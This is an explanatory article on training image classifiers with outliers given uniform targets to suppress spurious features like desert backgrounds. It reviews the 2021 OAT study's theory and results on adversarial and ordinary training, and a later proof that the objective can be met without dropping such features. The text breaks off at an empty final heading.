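# Training on Outliers with Uniform Targets to Suppress Undesirable Features: Method, Evidence and Limitations

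## What an undesirable feature is and what a uniform target does

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. It can use anything in a picture that helps it reproduce the labels, including the scenery, even if the people who labelled the picture had something else in mind. Training on outliers with uniform targets is one proposed remedy. Developers add pictures that belong to none of the classes and train the classifier to give every class the same probability on them. The hope is that if the classifier learns not to treat empty desert as evidence for any class, it will also stop treating desert as evidence for "camel" when a camel is standing in it.

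Cows and camels are the field's standard example. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a network trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", so it fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach. Real datasets have this bias too. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that camels appear in deserts more often than kangaroos do in CIFAR-100, a widely used collection of small labelled photographs. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, mention that a network might even label a lush hillside with no animals on it a "herd of grazing sheep".

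### Desirable, undesirable and spurious features

A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and can use for its prediction. A desirable feature, such as a camel's hump, indicates the class and still does so when the data change. An undesirable feature is one that the network uses even though it isn't part of what defines the class. A spurious feature is an undesirable feature that correlates with the label in the training data, such as the desert in photos of camels.

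A feature that correlates with a class in the data is spurious only if the classifier has learned to use it. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) gives the example of a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that predicts "hummingbird" for pictures of a bird feeder with no bird.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but machine-learning researchers rarely use the term that way. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, only 12 used a causal definition. By contrast, 126 treated a correlation as spurious because it would not generalise to new data, and 104 because it was irrelevant to the task. Relevance depends on the task someone has set. For example, one ImageNet picture in the class "tench", a freshwater fish, shows an angler holding up the catch. The angler is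 irrelevant only because ImageNet has a class for the fish and none for the person.

With outliers, the designer no longer has to judge each feature individually. *Task-Agnostic Undesirable Feature Deactivation Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, by Park, Song and colleagues, defines a feature as undesirable if, on average over the outliers, its strongest correlation with any class label reaches a threshold ρ. A desirable feature must correlate with the true label on the training data, at or above a second threshold ε, and must not be undesirable. The choice of outliers therefore determines which features count as undesirable. If the outliers were photographs of foxes, fur could count as undesirable, even for a classifier that has to tell camels from lorries.

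### Outliers and two kinds of change in the data

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the labelled training set. An outlier, or out-of-distribution (OOD) example, is here an input that belongs to none of the classes. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace an older, vaguer sense of the word to a 1969 definition of samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the rest, and note that "markedly" still has to be defined.

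Researchers also use "out-of-distribution" for two different changes, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the set of labels stays the same. A camel on a snowy road is still a camel, and a good classifier should label it as one. When a new class appears, such as a giraffe, no available label is correct and the classifier should not make a prediction. The first change tests whether a model generalises, and the second tests whether it can detect what it does not know. Uniform targets suit inputs like the giraffe, as well as an empty dune, which is an outlier even though it looks just like the background of many training pictures.

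### From activations to the loss

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. The penultimate layer produces a list of numbers called activations. For each class, the final layer multiplies each activation by its weight for that class and adds up the results to get a score, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

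Training needs a measure of error, usually cross-entropy. For a labelled image, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class, so a confident mistake produces a large error. When the target spreads over several classes, cross-entropy is the average of the negative logarithms for each class, weighted by the target. A uniform target over K classes gives each class a weight of 1/K.

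Outlier exposure (OE) adds the two kinds of error together:

loss = [average of −log p(correct class) over labelled images] + λ × [average of −(1/K) Σ log p(k) over outliers]

Here p(k) is the predicted probability of class k, the sum runs over all K classes, and λ sets how much the outliers matter.

Suppose a classifier with three classes, camel, cow and horse, receives a picture of an empty dune. One penultimate activation responds to sand and has the value 1 on this picture. Its weight is 2 for camel and 0 for the other classes, and nothing else contributes to the logits. The logits are then (2, 0, 0), and the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The uniform-target loss is about 1.57. Its minimum is log 3, or about 1.10, which the network reaches when all three probabilities are one third.

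The loss on an outlier equals the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, minus the average logit. Differentiating the first term with respect to a logit gives that class's probability, and differentiating the second gives 1/K. The gradient on each logit, which determines the direction and strength of the correction, is therefore the class's probability minus 1/K. With three classes, this is about 0.45 for camel and −0.23 for each of the others. Training moves against the gradient, so one step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, would change them to about (1.55, 0.23, 0.23). This would lower the camel probability to 0.65 and the loss to 1.31.

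Training adjusts weights, not logits, and the gradient on a final-layer weight is the gradient on the logit times the activation. Training on an empty dune therefore shrinks the weight from sand to camel. An activation that responds to humps is zero on that picture, so its final-layer weights don't change, and this selectivity makes the method appealing. But a labelled picture of a camel in the desert increases the weight from sand to camel, because the gradient on the camel logit is the camel's probability minus 1, which is negative. The balance between these effects depends on λ and on how much sand each set of pictures contains. The earlier layers also receive a gradient, so training can lower the loss by changing the activations instead of the final weights.

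### A loss built for detecting outliers

The papers that developed this loss addressed a different problem, that classifiers tend to be confident even about nonsense. In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) wanted to flag such inputs by their low confidence. Their "confidence loss" penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, from the uniform distribution to the network's prediction on outliers. This divergence (0.47 for the dune) equals the uniform-target cross-entropy minus the constant log K, so the two have the same gradient.

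Lee and colleagues warned that the extra term might harm classification, but in their tests accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, was 80.14% without it and 80.56% with it. To test detection, they trained the CIFAR-10 classifier with house-number images as outliers and set the detector to accept 95% of genuine CIFAR-10 images. Adding the term raised the share of house numbers it caught from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the share of indoor and outdoor scenes it caught, which were not used in training, fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. They then trained a second network to generate outliers close to the real data.

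Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and found that a large, varied collection of real images worked well enough without a generator. They fine-tuned classifiers with the outlier loss weighted by λ = 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, then tested them on kinds of outlier not used in training. With the CIFAR-10 detector set to catch 95% of outliers, training on outliers cut false alarms on ordinary images from 34.9% to 9.5%.

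They also chose λ to have a negligible effect on classification accuracy, which makes sense for a detector. A detector needs only a gap in confidence between camels and everything else, so the network may still use sand to recognise camels, provided its confidence is low on images of sand with no animal. Conversely, a network that does not use sand at all may still classify a llama as a camel with high confidence. Good detection scores are therefore weak evidence that a classifier has stopped relying on a feature. A separate group, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), used the loss to reduce that reliance in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*.

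### How to tell whether a classifier relies on a feature

Ordinary test accuracy will not reveal that a model relies on an undesirable feature. Developers usually split one pool of pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so both contain the same coincidences. If 95% of the camels are in deserts and 95% of the cows in pastures, a rule that looks only at the background scores 95% on both sets. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the experimenters broke the link between shape and position. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*,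 add that the validation data used to choose between models often contain the same correlation, so developers can end up favouring models that rely on the shortcut.

One answer is to measure accuracy separately for each group of examples. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form a group for every combination of label and spurious attribute and report the lowest accuracy in any group, called the worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender, their standard network classified hair colour correctly in 94.8% of all test pictures but only 41.1% of those in its worst group.

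Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports all four groups for a standard network on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds:

| Group | Training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% |

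These figures come from a single training run, but they show how an average can mislead. The network's overall accuracy on the test set was 85.8%. Weighting the four groups by their share of the training images, as a random split would, raises this to about 97%. Waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of the training images, so the network's failures on them barely lower the weighted average.

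Another approach is to reverse the correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green, labelled each one as low or high, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. A network that ignored colour could score at most 75%. A standard network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the test result means that the network was relying on colour.

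A low score in one group is more ambiguous, since its pictures may simply be harder. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a more direct comparison for text classifiers. It takes examples where a cue is present but the true label contradicts it, and measures how often the model still predicts the label that usually goes with the cue. It then compares that rate with the rate when the cue is absent.

Worst-group accuracy also measures only the finished predictor. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) points out that it does not show how the network's internal layers would behave if someone froze them and trained a new final layer on top. A classifier could stop using the desert in its predictions while its penultimate layer still encoded it, so a new final layer could use it again.

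Benchmarks also disagree on which remedies work. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group results and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. A gain on one dataset is therefore poor evidence that a method will help on another.

A more basic difficulty is that the method is meant to suppress features nobody has named, but an experimenter must choose a feature before forming groups, reversing a correlation or counting responses to a cue. A test built around backgrounds can show whether a classifier has stopped relying on them, but it does not measure reliance on texture, watermarks or patterns too fine for people to see.

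## The 2021 experiment that used unrelated images to remove undesirable features

In a 2021 study, Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University used outlier exposure to improve performance on the labelled classes. Earlier work on detection had treated any such improvement as a side effect. The group called their version out-of-distribution data augmented training (OAT) and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

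The version of the loss that Lee and colleagues used against deliberate attacks was not new either. In a revised version of their paper, they acknowledge that Augustin, Meinke and Hein had published a "practically identical" method in 2020 to reduce overconfidence. Lee and colleagues added a theory of why outliers should help classification, and experiments to test it.

### Adversarial examples and the need for more data

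Many of the features that concerned the group are invisible to people. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker could change each colour value by about 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A standard network classified 95.48% of ordinary test images correctly but got every image wrong under attack.

A common explanation is that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are faint patterns that correlate with the label but that an attacker can easily reverse. Robust features, such as the outline of an animal, still correlate with the label after small changes to the image. Adversarial training reduces reliance on non-robust features by altering each training image as an attacker would and training the network to classify the result correctly. However, it needs much more data than ordinary training.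 Some researchers add unlabelled images of the same classes and label them with another classifier, but suitable images can be hard to find and the labels can be wrong.

Unrelated images are much easier to collect, and Lee and colleagues had reason to think they might help. Other researchers had already trained a program on paintings, cartoons or medical images to produce small alterations that also fooled a classifier of ordinary photographs. This suggested that very different collections of images share non-robust features, and that a network could learn to ignore those features by training on images from any of these collections.

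### A model with one robust feature and many weak ones

The theory concerns a simplified classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, that receives a list of features instead of an image. On labelled data, the first feature, z₁, is robust and has mean y. The other d features are weak and non-robust, each with mean ηy and variance 1, where η measures how strongly the feature correlates with the label.

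On outliers, z₁ has mean zero and a small variance, because these images show neither class. The weak features are distributed as they are on labelled data, except that their mean is ηq, where q is a hidden label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the classes were cats and dogs, a photograph of a shirt might have a faint texture like that of cat pictures (q = +1) or dog pictures (q = −1), although no person would see either animal in it.

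The score s is the weighted sum of the features, and the two-class version of softmax, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns it into a probability for class +1. At the start, the robust feature has weight 0 and each weak feature has weight 1/d, so the score is the average of the weak features. On unaltered data with η = 0.5 and d = 100, this average has mean 0.5y and standard deviation 0.1, so its sign almost always matches the label. But an attacker who can shift every weak feature by a little more than 0.5 can usually reverse the prediction.

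### Why the weak features lose their weight

With two classes, the uniform target is 0.5, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the score s is σ(s) − 0.5. Lee and colleagues derive the effect on the weights in three theorems.

In Theorem 1, the attacker alters an outlier by moving each feature a distance λ in the direction that increases the loss. (Here λ is the size of the attack, not the weight on the outliers as in the formula for outlier exposure.) With a target of 0.5, the loss increases when the classifier becomes more confident in either class. The attacker therefore pushes the weak features further in the direction they already lean, which is usually q, and their mean moves from ηq to (η + λ)q. The robust feature does not move, because its weight is zero and moving it would not change the loss.

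Theorem 2 gives the effect on the weights. The gradient on a weight is (σ(s) − 0.5) times the value of its feature. After the attack the classifier is very confident, so the proof rounds σ(s) to 1 when q = +1 and to 0 when q = −1. This makes σ(s) − 0.5 equal to q/2, and the expected gradient on each weak feature's weight is

(q/2) × (η + λ)q = (η + λ)/2

because q² = 1. The hidden label cancels out. An outlier that resembles cats and one that resembles dogs both give a positive gradient, so both reduce the weight. The robust feature has mean zero on the outliers, so its expected gradient is zero.

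Suppose η = 2 and λ = 1. After the attack, the weak features average 3 when q = +1, so the gradient is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. When q = −1 they average −3, and the gradient is (−0.5) × (−3), which is again 1.5. Without rounding σ(3) from about 0.95 to 1, the gradient is about 1.36. The formula applies only while the classifier is confident. As the weights shrink, the score approaches zero and σ(s) approaches 0.5, so the gradient shrinks too and the weights settle near zero.

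A classifier that ignores the weak features needs the robust one, z₁, and training on the labelled images gives z₁ a positive weight. By Theorem 3, the attacker can then exploit z₁ too, which moves its mean on outliers from 0 to λq and makes the expected gradient on its weight (q/2) × λq = λ/2. In the example, this gradient is 0.5, compared with 1.5 for each weak feature. The outliers therefore reduce every feature's weight, but the weights of the weak features fall faster. Only the labelled images can raise the weight of z₁ again, so the balance between labelled images and outliers matters.

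### What the proofs assume

A second version of the theory covers ordinary, non-adversarial training with one desirable feature, z₁, and one undesirable feature, z₂. The expected gradient on the undesirable weight, w₂, is the average of (σ(w₂z₂) − 0.5) × z₂. If w₂ is positive, the two factors have the same sign, so their product is never negative and training reduces w₂. If w₂ is negative, training raises it towards zero. The expected gradient on the desirable weight, w₁, is about zero, but only because the theory assumes that the classifier barely uses z₁ to begin with.

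If the classifier does use z₁, its weight on z₁ shrinks too. For small scores, σ(s) − 0.5 is approximately s/4, so the gradient on each weight is about a quarter of the weight times the average squared value of its feature on the outliers. A feature therefore loses weight if it is active on the outliers, whether or not it correlates with any class. The desirable feature keeps its weight to the extent that the outliers barely activate it, which Lee and colleagues assume by giving it a much smaller variance than the undesirable one.

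The proofs also change only the final weights and keep the feature extractor (all the layers that turn an image into features) fixed, whereas OAT trains the whole network. The theoretical model also treats each feature as either robust or weak, but a real activation may respond to both a camel's hump and the sand behind it (feature entanglement). Reducing that activation's weight would then reduce the influence of both.

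Finally, the weak features have the same distribution in both datasets, apart from their connection to the true label. In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues use the heading "Assumption" for the claim that diverse image datasets share undesirable features. The theorems show what follows if this claim is true, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

### How OAT trains a network

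In each training step, half of the images are labelled and half are outliers. The adversarial version first alters the labelled images to increase the error on their true labels, and the outliers to push the predictions away from uniform. It then updates the network with the outlier-exposure loss, in which the weight on the outliers is now called α. The ordinary version uses the same loss but doesn't alter the images. Lee and colleagues set α to 1.0 in most experiments, but reduced it to 0.2 or 0.1 for ordinary training on their full ten-class ImageNet set. They trained the comparison networks on labelled images only, with the same batch size and number of steps. An OAT network therefore saw half as many labelled images, so its gains can't come from training on more of them.

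The main outlier source for CIFAR-10 was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from internet search engines. To select outliers, the group trained a classifier with eleven outputs, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for everything else. They ranked the collection by the classifier's confidence that an image belonged to "everything else", then used the top one million images for adversarial training and the top five million for ordinary training. CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of the same collection. The outliers therefore share their origin with the CIFAR-10 images, as well as their size of 32 by 32 pixels, and differ only in subject, which makes them a weak test of whether unrelated datasets share features.

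The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images no longer distribute it. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, the MIT and New York University professors who built it took it offline because it contained racist, sexist and otherwise offensive labels, and asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said that the images were too small and numerous for manual checks to guarantee the removal of all offensive content, and that the collection would not return. They withdrew it in mid-2020, before the OAT paper appeared at ICLR. Repeating the paper's main CIFAR experiments exactly would therefore require data that the creators have asked people not to use, although the experiments with other outlier sets don't have this problem.

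### Accuracy under attack

Lee and colleagues tested their networks with three kinds of attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes an image in many small steps that increase the cross-entropy loss. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack uses a different loss to raise the score of a wrong class and lower that of the correct one. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including one that does not use the network's gradients, and is the hardest of the three to withstand. They also combined OAT with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack.

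The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly:

| Labelled data and training | Unaltered | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.48 | 49.92 | 50.80 | 48.29 |
| The same with outliers | 86.63 | 56.77 | 52.38 | 49.98 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.24 | 55.69 | 54.04 | 52.83 |
| The same with outliers | 86.76 | 59.66 | 55.71 | 54.63 |
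| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 61.37 | 24.66 | 24.68 | 22.76 |
| The same with outliers | 61.54 | 30.02 | 27.85 | 25.36 |
| Ten-class ImageNet, adversarial training | 82.80 | 48.77 | 48.86 | 48.34 |
| The same with outliers | 81.91 | 59.03 | 54.69 | 53.83 |

Training with outliers improved robustness in every comparison, but by very different amounts. On CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, it raised accuracy by 6.85 points against PGD but only 1.69 points against AutoAttack, which is a harder test. The largest gain against AutoAttack was 5.49 points on ten-class ImageNet, where the outliers came from the other 990 ImageNet classes. That network's accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.89 points.

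The gains against CW attacks were also smaller than those against PGD, and giving the outliers more influence did not help. When the group increased α from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 57.45% to 59.48%, but accuracy under the corresponding CW attack fell from 52.65% to 51.24%, close to the 51.11% of a network trained without outliers. Lee and colleagues infer that the outliers contain relatively few of the features that CW attacks exploit. If they are right, OAT can suppress an undesirable feature only when the outlier set contains it.

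CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, achieved some of the improvement without any outliers. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.29% to 49.05%, about one point short of OAT. It also raised accuracy on unaltered images to 89.35%, while OAT lowered it slightly. The group recorded each network's best robustness on the test set during the later part of training, which inflates every network's score, and gave no measure of variation between runs. Differences of about a point are therefore hard to interpret.

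### Evidence that unrelated datasets share undesirable features

Outliers from other sources provide a better test of the shared-feature assumption. Lee and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, with three very different outlier sets: house numbers, characters from *The Simpsons* and photographs of fashion products. Accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack rose from 50.41% to between 53.27% and 53.88%. Accuracy under CW attacks rose by about one point or less, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

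From these results and similar ones on ImageNet, they concluded that diverse datasets share a space of undesirable features. They also noticed that collections without backgrounds, such as the fashion photographs, helped less, and suggested that non-robust features come from the visual complexity of natural images.

The experiments support this claim only indirectly. Nobody identified a particular pattern, found it in both datasets and showed that the network had stopped using it. The theory predicts an improvement if the datasets share features, but an improvement could have other causes, such as the network becoming less sensitive to fine detail in general. Still, it is hard to see how pictures of cartoon characters could make a classifier of animals and vehicles more robust unless the network processed some low-level patterns similarly in both kinds of image.

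### Accuracy in ordinary training

For ordinary training, Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on unaltered test images and averaged it over five runs. They report that outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 65.44% to 72.49% with only 2,500 labelled images. With all 50,000, the gain was much smaller, from 94.46% to 95.20%. Images of house numbers and Simpsons characters also helped with 2,500 labels but made no difference with the full set.

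The group had expected this pattern, because undesirable features should have more influence when labelled data are scarce. In a sample of 2,500 images, many properties correlate with a class purely by chance. A network that learns them will make mistakes on the test set, so suppressing them raises test accuracy. Other undesirable features, such as the desert behind the camel, are just as common in the test set, so a network that stopped using them would gain no accuracy and might lose some. The improvement therefore suggests that OAT reduces reliance on accidental correlations, but it provides little evidence about systematic ones.

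A test with random labels has a similar limitation. Lee and colleagues replaced the true CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, so that a network could reduce its training error only by memorising individual images. The standard network did so, while the OAT network's training error stayed high. They took this to mean that OAT makes a network learn only features that correlate strongly with the labels. The result does suggest that uniform targets hold back memorisation, although the OAT network would also have seen each labelled image about half as often in the same number of steps. But when the labels are true, a desert correlates strongly with "camel", so a network that learns only strongly correlated features would still learn that feature.

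The experiments did not include a known spurious feature, so they could not show whether the networks stopped using one. The researchers did not report worst-group accuracy or reverse a correlation between background and class. Outlier training can also reduce accuracy on noisy or re-lit images, but they did not report accuracy on such images.

Other techniques also reduced error in ordinary training, sometimes by more than OAT. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, cut the error rate on the full CIFAR-10 set from 5.54% to 4.11%, compared with 4.80% for OAT. Combining the two cut it to 3.88%, so outliers seem to contribute something that blending does not. Outliers also seem to add to the benefit of extra images with guessed labels. Those images alone cut the error rate to 4.72%, about the same as OAT, and using both kinds of extra data cut it to 4.47%.

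### The difficulty of choosing outliers

Results on ten-class ImageNet show how much depends on the outlier set. The group trained networks on either 100 labelled images or all 9,894, at two sizes in pixels. Their outliers came from Places365, a collection of scenes, from the other ImageNet classes, or from VisDA-17, a collection of objects without backgrounds. The table gives the percentage of unaltered test images classified correctly:

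| Outliers | 64 × 64, 100 labels | 64 × 64, all labels | 160 × 160, 100 labels | 160 × 160, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.90 | 86.93 | 33.36 | 90.91 |
| VisDA-17 | 36.21 | 86.71 | 35.93 | 91.23 |
| Places365 | 41.84 | 88.37 | 40.11 | 91.42 |
| Other ImageNet classes | 42.18 | 87.88 | 40.41 | 91.87 |

With 100 labels and the smaller images, VisDA-17 outliers reduced accuracy from 37.90% to 36.21%. With larger images, the same outliers raised it from 33.36% to 35.93%. In adversarial training on the smaller images, they raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.00% to 55.34%. The same outliers can therefore lower accuracy in one setting and raise it in another, even when the classes stay the same.

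Lee and colleagues observe that outliers generally worked better when they resembled the labelled images, but there were exceptions. For CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels, Simpsons characters raised accuracy from 24.41% to 27.04%, while outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-100 was drawn, raised it only to 26.13%. They list as a limitation of the method that it is difficult to predict whether a given outlier set will help.

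OAT's effect also depends on the classes. In another test, all ten ImageNet classes were breeds of dog. Adding outliers from other ImageNet classes to adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 53.64% to 48.24%, but raised accuracy under the CW attack from 14.81% to 17.10%. In ordinary training with all the labels, the outliers lowered accuracy slightly on small images, from 75.77% to 75.17%, but raised it on larger ones, from 81.22% to 83.16%. Lee and colleagues suspect that shrinking the pictures had removed many of the details that distinguish one breed from another. They think OAT helps when a network has too many features available, but not when it has too few.

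Outliers can also resemble the labelled images too closely. In *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*, Lee and Lee (2022), two members of the group, tested OAT with the 100,000 ImageNet pictures closest to CIFAR-10. They reported 51.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.93% for TRADES without outliers. The theory would predict this result, because a uniform target reduces the weight of any feature that is active on the outliers, and pictures so close to the labelled classes probably contain their robust features as well.

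### What later work kept

Park and colleagues later kept the idea that outliers can reveal undesirable features. They credit OAT with removing the contribution of such features to a classifier's last layer, but their own method applies the constraint to the penultimate layer. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the OAT study for the observation that extra data help adversarial training more than ordinary training. Its method softens the targets of labelled images in proportion to how hard they are to learn, and uses no outliers.

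Lee and Lee kept the uniform target, but only for images that have little in common with the labelled classes. Their method, BiaMAT, briefly trains a classifier on the labelled data and then checks its confidence on each additional image. Low-confidence images get a uniform target, while high-confidence images keep the labels from their own dataset, which the network learns through a separate output layer.

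They justify the split by comparing uniform targets with the original labels in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Without additional images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.53%. With Places365 images, uniform targets gave 49.24% and the original labels 48.88%. With ImageNet, which has more in common with CIFAR-10, the original labels did better, at 50.33% against 49.81% for uniform targets. BiaMAT, which chooses between the two for each image, reached 50.78% with ImageNet.

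This rule suits adversarial robustness better than it suits the problem of the camel in the desert. The classifier was confident about roughly three quarters of ImageNet's grey-whale pictures and a similar share of its docks and sandbars, so BiaMAT gives most of these pictures their original labels. Lee and Lee point out that these classes share backgrounds with CIFAR-10 classes, such as the ocean behind both whales and ships. But an outlier showing the sea with no ship in it could teach a classifier not to treat the sea as evidence for "ship", and it would need a uniform target to do so.

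## A proof that the objective can be met without dropping any feature

A classifier can meet the uniform target on a picture of the sea with no ship in two ways. It can stop using the sea as evidence for "ship", or it can get better at detecting when a picture has no ship, while still using the sea as evidence in every other picture. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem implying that the second gives a lower loss whenever the sea helps to predict the labels. They proved it to explain how outlier detectors work, so applying it to spurious features is an inference.

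### The ideal prediction for an image

The theorem describes the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible expected loss. For an image x and a class y, it predicts

p(y|x) = p(i|x) × p(y|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x)) / K

Here K is the number of classes, and i stands for "in-distribution". p(y|x,i) is the probability that x has the label y if it comes from the labelled source, which is what an ideal classifier would predict after ordinary training. p(i|x) is the probability that x comes from that source rather than the outlier set. It depends on how common such images are in the two sources and on the weight λ that the loss gives outliers. If an image is nine times as common in the labelled source as in the outlier set, p(i|x) is 0.9 when λ is 1 and about 0.95 when λ is 0.5.

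The derivation takes a few lines. Fix one image x, and let q(k) be the probability that the classifier gives to class k. A fraction p(i|x) of the images like x come from the labelled source, with labels in the proportions p(k|x,i). The rest are outliers with uniform targets. The expected loss on x is therefore

−p(i|x) Σ p(k|x,i) log q(k) − (1 − p(i|x)) Σ (1/K) log q(k) = −Σ s(k) log q(k)

where s(k) = p(i|x) × p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K. The values of s(k) add up to 1, so the right-hand side is the cross-entropy between two distributions, s and q. This equals the entropy of s, which the classifier cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between s and q, which is zero only when q = s. The best prediction is therefore s, as in the theorem. Bitterwolf and colleagues reach the same result with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising a function under constraints.

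This argument minimises the loss for each image separately, so it assumes that the classifier can change its prediction on one image without changing its predictions on others.

### What the ideal classifier does with the background

Suppose there are two classes, camel and cow, and a photograph shows an animal in a desert, too far away to identify. If 90% of the labelled photographs like this one show camels, ordinary training would ideally give "camel" a probability of 0.9, purely because of the desert. With outlier exposure, the ideal prediction depends on p(i|x):

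- If no outlier looks like this photograph, p(i|x) is 1 and the prediction is still 0.9.
- If p(i|x) is 0.5, the prediction is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.
- If such photographs occur only among the outliers, p(i|x) is 0 and the prediction is 0.5.

Including empty deserts in the outlier set does not change the first case, because a photograph of an empty desert contains no distant animal. The ideal classifier gives 0.5 to the empty desert and 0.9 to the desert with a speck in it.

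At 0.7, the classifier still chooses "camel". The formula multiplies every class's probability by the same number and adds the same constant, so the most probable class stays the same unless p(i|x) is zero. Augustin and Hein (2020), in *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting*, had already made this point about a similar formula for unlabelled collections that include some images of the labelled classes. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Sampling*, proved that outliers with random labels also leave the ideal classifier's choices unchanged if every class is equally likely. If training reached the ideal, outliers would therefore not change accuracy on the labelled classes, including worst-group accuracy.

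Real classifiers also make mistakes that an ideal one would not. A cow in plain view in a desert always has the label "cow", so the ideal classifier gets it right under either loss. An ordinary, imperfectly trained network may still call it a camel. The theorem does not show whether outliers would help such a network, only that the objective does not require it to stop using the desert as a feature.

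### How a network can meet the target and keep the feature

The three-class classifier from the first section shows how this could happen inside a network. Its "sand" activation was 1 on an empty dune and had a weight of 2 for "camel". Suppose another activation, "animal", is 1 when a picture contains an animal and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, can then compute max(0, sand − animal). This is 1 on an empty dune and 0 on any picture with an animal.

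If the new unit has a weight of −2 for "camel", the camel logit on the empty dune is 2 − 2 = 0. All three classes get a probability of one third, and the loss is at its minimum of log 3. The gradient on each logit is the probability minus one third, which is now zero, so training on the dune no longer reduces the weight from sand to camel. But on a picture of a cow in a desert, the new unit is 0 and the sand still adds 2 to the camel logit.

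A linear model, which only adds up its features with fixed weights, cannot do this. Let its score for camel over cow be a × sand + b × hump + c × animal + d. A uniform target on an empty dune requires a + d = 0, and one on an empty car park requires d = 0, so a must be zero. The model then ignores sand in pictures of animals too. In practice, the labelled images push a up while the outliers push it down, and it ends up somewhere in between. Lee and colleagues used a linear model in their theory of OAT, which is why the undesirable weight had to shrink.

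Linear models can also mislead about which background features a network learns. In *Feature contamination* (2024), background features uncorrelated with the label cancel out of a linear model's gradients but not a two-layer ReLU network's, so the network learns them even though they are useless for prediction. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes simulations in which a two-layer network kept a spurious feature after learning the real signal, with separate groups of units handling each. Neither study used outliers, but both suggest that a network can retain features it does not need.

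Recognising outliers also seems to be easy for a network. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that under certain conditions, with enough data and a large enough model, an ordinary classifier's gradients separate outliers from in-distribution images with few errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from OpenImages, a large and varied collection of photographs. When it accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it wrongly accepted only 0.04% of new OpenImages pictures.

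### Background classes and energy-based training

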